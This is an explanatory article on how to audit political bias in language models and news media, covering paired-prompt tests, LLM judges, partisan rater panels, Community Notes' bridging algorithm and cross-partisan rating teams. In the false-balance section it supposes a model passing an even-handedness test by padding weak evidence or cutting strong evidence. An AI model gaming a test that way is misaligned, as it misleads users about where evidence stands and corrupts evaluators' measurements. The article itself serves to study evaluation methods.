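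The mix of topics also affects the result. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them. Choosing those weights would require another disputed judgment, since Republicans and Democrats rank issues differently.

*Poli-Bias* uses much stricter mirrored scenarios. It takes 61 scenarios in which one country commits a violation of international law against another, then swaps the two countries' names and changes nothing else. It also runs the scenarios with invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and with real pairs that have no serious recent conflict, such as France and Germany. These controls show how much two replies differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

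On a scale from 0 to 15, where higher scores mean more unequal treatment, the smaller of two OpenAI open-weight models scored 4.53 for countries in conflict or political tension and 3.75 for the controls. Most of its apparent bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency. All seven models scored higher on the real disputes than on the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. An auditor of American politics could create a similar baseline by sending the same prompt twice, either unchanged or with trivial changes in wording, and counting how often the judge calls the replies unequal.

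American policy disputes rarely allow such a clean swap. Replacing "Russia" with "Ukraine" leaves the described events unchanged, but changing a name doesn't turn an argument for gun control into an argument against it. The closest equivalent is to keep a proposal fixed and change the party that sponsors it, as Chen and colleagues did with parliamentary motions. Even a clean swap isn't perfect, because a model may accept a scenario for one country and reject it as implausible for the other. One of the Chinese Qwen models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of the real disputes.

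### When equal depth gives false balance

Equal treatment can mislead users when the evidence for the two sides is unequal. One of Anthropic's task types is a request for research that supports a position. An auditor could use it to request research showing that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and research showing that it does not.

An accurate reply to the first request would be short. The best-known study to suggest a link described 12 children, and The Lancet, which published it in 1998, retracted it in 2010. An accurate reply to the second could cite far more evidence, including a Danish study of more than 650,000 children that found no increased risk of autism after vaccination. A judge who compares the statistics, examples and expert testimony in the two replies could easily decide the second is better. The pair would then fail the test, even though the model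 had described the research correctly.

The model could pass by padding the first reply with weak studies and leaving out the retraction, or by cutting the second reply to a vague paragraph. Either change would suggest to users that the evidence is roughly even, a false balance that Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism".

False balance could change a model's ranking. Suppose 135 of the 1,350 pairs had evidence as lopsided as this, and the judge failed every pair with unequal depth. A model that treated the two sides equally on all the other pairs would score 90 percent if it reported the lopsided evidence accurately, and 100 percent if it exaggerated the weaker evidence every time.

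Anthropic's scoring rules offer some protection, because accuracy is one of the criteria for explanations. A judge who knows the research could decide that a short, correct reply is just as helpful as a long one, but would then be relying on an unwritten answer key.

The problem is smaller for persuasive essays. A student preparing for a debate may want the strongest case for an unpopular policy, and the request justifies a one-sided reply. Auditors can fairly expect equal effort and skill on essays for opposing sides, as long as the model doesn't invent evidence for either.

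To avoid rewarding false balance, OpenAI's judge penalizes uneven coverage only on subjects with "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so a reply that says the MMR vaccine does not cause autism should lose no points. This requires classifying viewpoints as legitimate or not, which GPT-5 thinking does under OpenAI's instructions. That is easy for vaccines and autism but much harder for puberty blockers for transgender minors. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for access to such care in 2023, while England's National Health Service stopped prescribing the drugs routinely in 2024 because it considered the evidence too weak. An auditor who treats the Academy's position as settled will accept a one-sided reply that another auditor would call biased.

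For factual subjects, an auditor can compare the standards of evidence a model applies instead of the depth of its answers. The auditor could choose one false claim that appeals more to the right and one that appeals more to the left, such as the claim that nuclear power kills more people than coal per unit of electricity. If experts consider the two claims about equally wrong, the model should correct both about equally firmly. This test requires an expert answer key for those claims, but it doesn't reward a model for making bad evidence look good.

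### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue on philosophical and technical grounds that no test or training method can deliver perfect neutrality. Neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility, and is hard to verify because an observer can't foresee all the effects of a reply or know for certain what the model's designers intended. On the technical side, the people who produce training data and rate replies have political views, and because models generate text partly at random, even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a biased reply.

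They don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of them concern individual replies. If a user asks how much of a state's budget should go to schools, a model could:

- refuse to answer, which favors neither side but doesn't help the user;
- avoid the question by giving a related fact, such as the current share, though some readers may take that figure as a recommendation;
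- present all the reasonable views, which is informative but can be long and can create false balance;
- give a one-sided answer and label it as one-sided, which is open about the bias but doesn't remove it.

Fisher and colleagues consider several approximations of neutrality useful, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests already favor some over others. Both tests count refusals against a model. Anthropic's gives credit for opposing perspectives, while OpenAI's deducts points for missing ones and for opinions that the model presents as its own. A model that gave frank, clearly labeled opinions would probably do badly on OpenAI's test, although labeling is one of those approximations.

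The other four approaches apply to a whole system or to the market. A company can treat every user the same, give each user a model that matches their politics, or disclose a model's bias. Society can also rely on many models with different slants. OpenAI's standard, under which a model's objectivity should not change with the slant of the prompt, is closest to treating every user the same.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, sees some merit in having several models with different politics, because then no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there is "no clean solution", because a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. In a market of openly partisan models, a low score for equal treatment would confirm what users already knew. An auditor would learn more by checking whether each model is honest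 about its slant.

### Using language models as judges

Reading both replies for each of 1,350 prompt pairs takes people a long time, so Anthropic and OpenAI both use LLM judges. This makes large tests practical but adds another possible source of bias. The conflict of interest is clearest when a model grades itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's test and GPT-5 thinking did in OpenAI's.

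The Claude judge gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model, so Anthropic's results show no obvious favoritism toward Claude. But Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in a particular way, so a Claude judge may still prefer replies that fit the same idea of fairness, whichever company's model wrote them.

Anthropic checked this by having other models grade replies to 250 of the prompts. Sonnet 4.5's verdict on whether a pair was even-handed matched GPT-5's 92 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94 percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than human graders, who agreed 85 percent of the time, but the human figure comes from a separate, similar evaluation.

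The 92 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. If two judges each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic reports almost the same figure, 0.55, for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. If each judge fails 10 of every 100 pairs and they agree on 92, only 6 pairs fail with both judges. The judges therefore agree much less about which replies are unequal, and an auditor most wants to find those replies.

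The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex, or in which one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude failed those pairs. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on the choice of judge. Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the two judges' overall even-handedness scores for the models. This is weak evidence of reliability, because with only six models, one outlier such as Llama 4 can account for much of the correlation.

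Even if the judges agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong. Agreement shows that their answers are reliable, but not that they are valid, meaning that they reflect what the auditor wants to measure. Two models that learned from similar text may both treat academic studies as strong evidence and religious tradition as weak evidence. They would then agree about a pair of essays on abortion, but many religious conservatives would reject both verdicts. Human graders may disagree because they are careless, but they may also have a real dispute about fairness that consistent LLM judges would hide.

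Users' perceptions are one reason to doubt that a high score proves equal treatment. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. The study used different prompts and earlier models, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores, but it shows why an auditor should compare an LLM judge's ratings with those of people from both parties.

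### How far judges differ in 2026 studies

The July 2026 audit *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated articles about 1,394 politicians from around the world on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favor. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25 percent neutral. Exact agreement among the judges was 24 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.403, where 1 is perfect agreement.

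An auditor who used only DeepSeek as a judge would have reported bias in 16 percent of Grokipedia's articles, and one who used only Claude would have reported 85 percent. All four judges nevertheless found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia but showed the smallest gap between the two. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many articles are biased. However, the auditors had not yet checked any ratings against human judgments, so all four judges could be making the same mistake.

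*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) had a different problem with validity. It used an automated classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a politician's biography supported liberals or conservatives. In one test case, the sentences described Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signing a bill to restrict abortion in 2019. The classifier gave Wikipedia's sentence almost no chance of having a conservative author and Grokipedia's a nearly 100% chance, apparently because Grokipedia's began by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

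That phrase may show sympathy for DeWine's view, but it also describes him accurately. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier cannot tell taking sides from describing positions. They found that the more conservative a politician was, the more conservative the article's author appeared, and that this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The pattern also appeared among articles of similar length, so length alone does not explain it. Grokipedia may endorse politicians' views more often, or it may only mention them more often. They say that separating the two explanations would require annotating individual sentences.

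*Poli-Bias* tested its judge more thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every pair of replies twice, once in each order, because LLM judges can favor whichever reply comes first. A second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the real disputes but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Hiding the countries' names from Claude hardly changed its scores, which suggests it wasn't favoring particular countries.

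Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' results. The kappa was 0.75 between the two people and 0.50 between Claude and the people. The researchers had chosen half of those pairs for strong disagreement. On the other half, drawn at random, the kappas were 0.81 and 0.69. Claude was therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater on typical pairs, but a worse one on difficult pairs. The human raters judged legal scenarios about foreign conflicts, so these results are weak evidence of how well Claude would judge essays on abortion or gun control.

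Judges can also agree on a ranking but share a mistaken idea of the center. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate segments of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Its ratings agreed closely with those of trained human raters, and the researchers replicated their main results with four other LLMs of differing political leanings. From 2017 to 2020, Fox News averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, so Fox was about 25 points from the midpoint and MSNBC about 16.

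If the real center were at 54.6 on this scale, the two channels would have been equally far from it. The ranking of the channels would stay the same, but the finding that Fox was more partisan in those years would disappear. The checks make such an error less likely, but they can't rule it out if the human raters and the models misplace the center in the same way. An auditor can test for that by recording the raters' politics and comparing where liberals and conservatives place the center.

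## Using raters from opposing parties

An auditor who doubts that a language model can find the political center can instead ask Democrats and Republicans to read the audited model's answers and report whether they see a slant. An answer counts as neutral when they see none. The auditor needs no answer key, but still has to choose the questions, recruit the raters and decide what to do when the parties disagree.

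### What 10,007 Americans saw

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions, on topics such as tariffs, school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans each made 18 evaluations, for a total of 180,126. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer said in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that raters chose which answer was more biased, or said that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias.

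Both parties saw most of the models as leaning left. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw a left slant in nearly every model's answer. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's.

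On the study's scale, zero means no perceived slant and negative numbers mean a slant toward Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and raters saw it as leaning toward Democrats on 27 topics and neither way on three. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Raters saw it as leaning toward Democrats on six topics, toward Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

The death penalty question shows what raters were reacting to. An answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning, but they saw one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning, so they were not calling every chatbot answer left-leaning.

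The ranking of companies was less stable than the overall direction. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers the major models released by late summer 2025, Grok replaced OpenAI's models as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall shows results by party. Companies replace their models every few months, but Hall told Harrison that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly.

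Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. Raters then saw less slant and thought the answers were better. The drop in perceived slant was larger among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides", so part of the improvement may have come from sounding careful. Some of it was more substantial. For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides.

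The researchers chose questions that involve competing values, and they don't think their raters mistook facts for slant. Still, they caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers may want to use. Hall describes a February 2024 case in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. That answer was terrible, even though raters might well have found no partisan slant in it.

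### When each side sees the same text as hostile

The obvious objection to using partisans as raters is that they tend to see bias against their own side. In the classic demonstration, published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre in two refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought the same broadcasts were biased in Israel's favor. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

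If the hostile media effect had driven the chatbot ratings, Republicans would have reported a left slant and Democrats a right slant. Democrats mostly reported a left slant too, which favors their own party. The hostile media effect can't explain that, and it is the best reason to believe the study's finding about the direction of the slant.

The effect could still explain part of the gap between the two parties' estimates of the slant. Republicans may exaggerate a slant that annoys them, and Democrats may overlook one they like. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their own party. That could mean that ChatGPT leans left, that Republicans are more suspicious of it, or both. The true size of the slant may lie between the two parties' estimates, but not necessarily halfway.

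Ratings from opposing parties measure slant rather than political bias, because agreement about which way an answer leans doesn't show that the slant is unjustified. A Democrat who says that an answer leans left may mean only that Democrats usually give that answer, and may think it is correct.

Comparing answers in pairs may also shift what raters see as neutral. If most models lean left, a balanced answer will often appear beside a left-leaning one and may look more conservative than it would alone. Random pairing spreads this effect across the models but doesn't remove it.

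Finally, raters may answer insincerely. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) lists "expressive" responses, which people give to send a partisan message, among the limits of crowdsourced ratings. An auditor can test for this by mixing in a few texts that people wrote to lean clearly left or right. If many Republicans rate the right-leaning texts as left-wing, they are probably not judging the text itself.

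### Why an average needs a gap beside it

Suppose 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans rate an answer from −2 (slanted left) to +2 (slanted right). The Democrats' average rating is −0.2 and the Republicans' is −1.2. The raw mean is (60 × −0.2 + 40 × −1.2) / 100 = −0.6.

That figure depends on how many raters from each party signed up. If each party's average rating stayed the same, the raw mean would be −0.4 with 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, and −1.0 with the numbers reversed. The party-balanced mean gives each party's raters equal total weight, so it would be (−0.2 + −1.2) / 2 = −0.7 in both cases. AllSides, a company that rates the slant of news outlets, also balances its raters politically.

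Balancing makes the estimate less precise, though not by much unless one party has few raters. If ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the party-balanced mean is about 0.10 with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and about 0.17 with 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

Now suppose Democrats rate a second answer +0.5 and Republicans rate it −0.5.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party-balanced mean | Gap |
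|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Second answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The second answer has a perfectly neutral mean, but both parties think it favors their opponents. If an auditor published only the mean, this answer would look the same as one in which nobody saw any slant. Readers need the mean as well as the gap, because the gap is 1.0 for both answers even though the parties agree that the first one leans left.

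The auditor should also say which party gave which rating. If Democrats had rated the second answer −0.5 and Republicans +0.5, the mean would still be zero and the gap would be the same size, but each side would think the answer favored its own views. Stray and colleagues use a measure that separates these cases better because it requires high and equal approval from both sides, so an answer that annoys both scores badly.

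Neither mean in this example includes independents, who are a large share of the American public. An auditor could sort them by the party they lean toward, give them a third of the weight, or report them separately. The choice can change the result, so the auditor should make it before seeing the ratings.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across viewpoints

Averaging the ratings lets one side's enthusiasm cancel out the other side's objections. A stricter rule, called bridging, counts a text as good only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The largest such system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and X displays only the notes that raters with different viewpoints find helpful.

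Twitter's first rule for its pilot was simpler: at least 84 percent of ratings had to be "helpful". If 90 conservatives and 10 liberals rated a note, it could pass without a single liberal's approval. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement that they had developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

- the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful;
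- the rater's own leniency;
- the note's helpfulness, which the researchers call its intercept;
- the rater's viewpoint factor multiplied by the note's viewpoint factor.

The system learns the viewpoint factors from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together on a line. The product in the last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, labels it "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or lower, and seeks more ratings if it is in between.

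A simplified example shows why support from one side isn't enough. Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the first two terms add up to 0.4 for every rater. Right-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and left-leaning raters have −1.

If everyone on both sides rates a note helpful, the other two terms must together add 0.6 for both groups. This requires an intercept of 0.6 and a viewpoint factor of 0, so X displays the note.

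If only right-leaning users rate a second note, and all of them call it helpful, many combinations of intercept and viewpoint factor would fit their ratings, such as 0.6 and 0, or 0 and 0.6. To choose among them, the system penalizes the square of each value, weighting the intercept five times as heavily (0.15) as the viewpoint factor (0.03). The combination with the lowest total penalty is an intercept of 0.1 and a viewpoint factor of 0.5. The system therefore attributes most of the praise to shared politics, and the note stays hidden.

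If left-leaning users then rate the second note "not helpful", the solution in this example is still 0.1 and 0.5, because the system had already treated their missing ratings as "not helpful" ratings.

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several additions in the current system, including separate models for particular topics and groups and a limit on how far a note's viewpoint factor may be from zero.

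### Where bridging works and where it fails

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who did not take part in the program. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw notes the algorithm had selected were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey compared the algorithm with the 84 percent rule. Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the results may overstate the chosen algorithm's advantage.

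Bridging did not remove the difference between the parties. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found notes more trustworthy than plain labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics.

The main weakness is that most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that X had displayed only 10 percent of 437,396 notes. A review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with proposed notes never got one with helpful status. It also cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, that users never saw 74 percent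 of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election. Many proposed notes are poor and deserve to stay hidden, but that doesn't explain why accurate ones stay hidden too. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), some researchers suspect that bridging cannot moderate the most polarized content, perhaps by design.

An auditor who borrows the rule will probably have the same problem. Answers about national parks may win approval from both parties, while no answer about abortion does. If the auditor reports only the answers that pass, the audit will omit the most contested questions. The report should list the questions on which no model's answer passed, and it should not describe those answers as biased, because the topic itself may have kept them from winning approval from both parties.

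Agreement can also break down after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once X displayed a note, the number of ratings jumped. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Some of this rating is organized. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note lost its status after about a day, though the timing doesn't prove the campaign caused it. An audit that recruits its own raters is much harder to attack this way than an open website. The auditor should still collect all the ratings before publishing any, so that raters can't react to the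 result.

X tries to protect the system by discarding unreliable raters. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, a rater's early ratings had to match the provisional outcome at least 66 percent of the time. Together with a filter on note authors, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. Such a test would exclude careless raters, but it might also exclude sincere ones with unusual views. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that rewarding agreement pushes minority raters toward the majority, and that a system should instead weight raters by their demonstrated reliability. In an audit, it is safer to exclude raters for failing attention checks or answering repeated items inconsistently than for disagreeing with the group.

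Bridging also depends on measuring the right disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. The first factor matched the left-right divide. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had displayed 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second factor's scale and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. They accept that some of the notes X didn't display may simply have been less helpful.

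The same thing could happen in an audit that balances its panel only by party. If nearly all the Democrats and Republicans on the panel trust health authorities, both groups may approve of an answer about vaccine mandates that distrustful people in both parties would call slanted. Paid survey-takers may differ from other Americans in ways like this, so an auditor should measure trust in institutions as well as party. In other countries, divisions over language, religion or region may matter more than the left-right divide.

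### Replacing fact-checkers with a balanced panel

Besides rating slant or helpfulness, a politically balanced panel can judge whether a claim is true, which would give auditors an answer key that doesn't come from professional fact-checkers.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand compared ratings by laypeople and professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

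This is a good result for people who did no research, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.6. Laypeople who preferred the Democratic Party, knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Balancing the crowd therefore probably reduces its agreement with professionals somewhat but makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan.

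Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues used balanced panels in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024) to study a complaint much like the one about chatbots. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. By mid-2021, users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to have lost their accounts as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. This difference could reflect political bias by Twitter, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

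A conservative could object that liberal fact-checkers had decided which sites were low-quality. Mosleh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with quality ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, and again with ratings from Republicans alone. The difference in sharing remained both times. The study shows that a neutral rule against low-quality news could have produced unequal suspensions, but it doesn't prove that Twitter treated the two groups alike, because the researchers could not see why it had suspended each account. The test with Republican raters is the most persuasive part, and an auditor can copy it by checking whether a finding holds when all the raters come from the party it disfavors.

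Lay panels suit claims that an ordinary reader can judge, such as whether a headline is plausible. They are poor at answering technical questions, such as how top tax rates affect reported income. Chatbots' replies are usually longer and more technical than headlines. Wojcik and colleagues note that research on crowds has had mixed results. In some studies, even well-informed laypeople did worse than professional fact-checkers, while in another, a large enough informed panel did better than three expert journalists.

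### Asking people whether their own view is there

An answer can seem neutral to both parties because it is bland. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people whether an answer represented their own perspective. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society considers reasonable.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant worked on three questions from a set of 60, 15 of which came from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. For each question, participants wrote their own view, then rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted on statements other participants had written. The researchers used these votes, not party membership, to sort people into groups with similar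 views. A model covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it rates the model's answer at least 4 on average, and the model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

The researchers found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with one mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the number of people who held it, the same answer would score about 0.66.

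The models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it, the score would be only 0.69. These figures are uncertain because the groups were small. With about 60 people per question, a viewpoint with 5 percent support had roughly three raters, so one dissatisfied rater could determine whether a model counted as covering it.

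Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with perceived slant, using the seven models and 15 questions the two studies shared. The models that seemed more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models that seemed most slanted, represented the most viewpoints on these questions. The researchers suggest that neutrality and representation may trade off. With only seven models, though, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

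Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They replaced the human ratings with Gemini's predictions for one model at a time, and reported an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original scores. But each comparison kept the human ratings for the other seven models, which makes a high correlation likely. The rank correlation between Gemini's eight predicted scores and the eight human ones is only about 0.26. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while the human raters ranked it seventh.

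## Building a cross-partisan audit team

Survey raters react to answers, but someone else usually writes the questions, sets the scoring rules and interprets the results. On a cross-partisan team, people with opposing political views do that work. Most experience with such teams comes from companies that rate the slant of American news outlets.

### Deciding who is left, right or center

The simplest way to find out members' politics is to ask them. AllSides, which labels outlets on a five-step scale from Left to Right, has its reviewers rate themselves with its own quiz.

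Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a chart of news outlets' bias and reliability, uses a more elaborate method. Its founder describes how it sorted its analysts in *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021). The analysts placed themselves on 18 issues, from −2 for "decidedly to the left" to +2 for "decidedly to the right". The company initially classified analysts as left-leaning or right-leaning if their total was more than 10 points from zero, and as centrist if it was less than 4 points from zero. For those in between, it relied mostly on how they described themselves.

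Under these rules, an analyst who was decidedly left on nine issues and decidedly right on the other nine would total zero. The company would at first put that person in the same group as someone with no strong views, although the two might read an article about abortion very differently.

Ad Fontes has since added more checks. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) lists a self-assessment on 23 topics, the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz, and a peer review in which analysts say where they think their colleagues belong. The peer review is probably the most useful, because colleagues on either side may not see self-described centrists as centrists.

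Both companies divide people into three groups, which leaves out many political views. AllSides acknowledges that the Democrat on a panel may be a moderate rather than a progressive, and that a panel may have no libertarian. A team can't represent every view, but it can have at least two people in each group. If it has only one conservative, nobody can tell whether an unusual score from that person reflects conservative politics or personal taste.

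A politically balanced team can still be lopsided in other ways. Most Ad Fontes analysts have a bachelor's degree, half have completed a graduate program, and the most common backgrounds are journalism, teaching and library work. People with these backgrounds may be unusually trusting of institutions, and trust in institutions was the second divide that Andreou and Sirivianos found among Community Notes raters.

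### Scoring alone before talking

An AllSides editorial panel has six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, center and right. Members first review a news outlet and judge its bias on their own. They then discuss their judgments, and some change their minds. Each member then rates the outlet from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). AllSides averages the ratings within each group and then averages the three results. The panel can replace that average only if everyone present agrees on the new number.

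Ad Fontes analysts meet on Zoom in threes, one from each group. Each reads an article and scores its bias from −42 to +42 and its reliability from 0 to 64. A facilitator then shows all the scores at once. If the three analysts' scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, Ad Fontes averages them. Otherwise, the analysts explain their reasoning and may revise their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel rates the article.

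If auditors score alone before the discussion, a confident speaker can't sway their initial scores. An audit team should record scores both before and after the discussion, because the difference shows who gave way. If the conservatives moved toward the liberals in nine discussions out of ten, readers would want to know, and the final average wouldn't show it.

The rule for settling disputes can matter more than the discussion. Suppose three reviewers score a chatbot's answer on AllSides' scale. The left-leaning reviewer gives it 0, the centrist −0.5 and the right-leaning reviewer −4.

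- The average is −1.5, which AllSides would call Lean Left.
- A majority vote would call the answer Center, because two of the three scores fall in that band.
- A team that required consensus would have no finding.
- A team that published dissents would report that two members saw almost no slant and the conservative saw a strong one.

Averaging gives auditors a reason to exaggerate: the conservative could move the result from −1.5 to about −2.2 by answering −6. Exaggerating doesn't help under majority rule, but the centrist then decides whenever the other two disagree, so whoever picks the centrist has a lot of influence over the finding. Requiring consensus protects a minority from being outvoted, but one stubborn member can block a result, and a tired one may give in. For contested questions, reporting the average together with the dissent loses the least information.

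### How closely the raters agree

Otero and colleagues report a standard deviation of about three points between analysts, which is small on an 84-point scale where each category of bias is 12 points wide. But they don't say whether they calculated it from scores before or after discussion, and the eight-point rule pushes scores together. The figure also doesn't show whether the differences between analysts are random or political. If right-leaning analysts consistently scored articles three points further left than their colleagues did, that would matter much more to a political audit than three points of noise.

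AllSides publishes less about individual reviewers and more about how political groups differ. Its *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) reports a survey in which 438 people rated headlines and stories on a scale from −9 to +9 without knowing which outlet had published them.

| Outlet | Average | How raters' political groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| MS NOW | −5.08 (Left) | All groups said Left |
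| Newsweek | −1.53 (Lean Left) | Raters furthest left said Center |
| CBS News | −1.52 (Lean Left) | All groups said Lean Left |
| The Hill | −1.15 (Lean Left) | Left-leaning and center raters said Center |
| The Daily Wire | +3.5 (Right) | Right-leaning raters said Lean Right |

In the AllSides survey, no group put an outlet on the left that another group put on the right. When groups disagreed, people tended to see outlets on their own side as closer to the center. The survey covered only ten pieces of content from each outlet. AllSides also invites readers to sign up, so the raters may not resemble the general public.

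AllSides doesn't treat such surveys as final. In its 2022 survey, blind raters put the BBC at Lean Left, while the company's own rating was Center. AllSides combines surveys, panels, reader feedback and outside data, and says that the final decision is subjective. That flexibility may produce better ratings, but it also lets the company's staff choose between conflicting results. An audit team should decide in advance which method prevails when results conflict.

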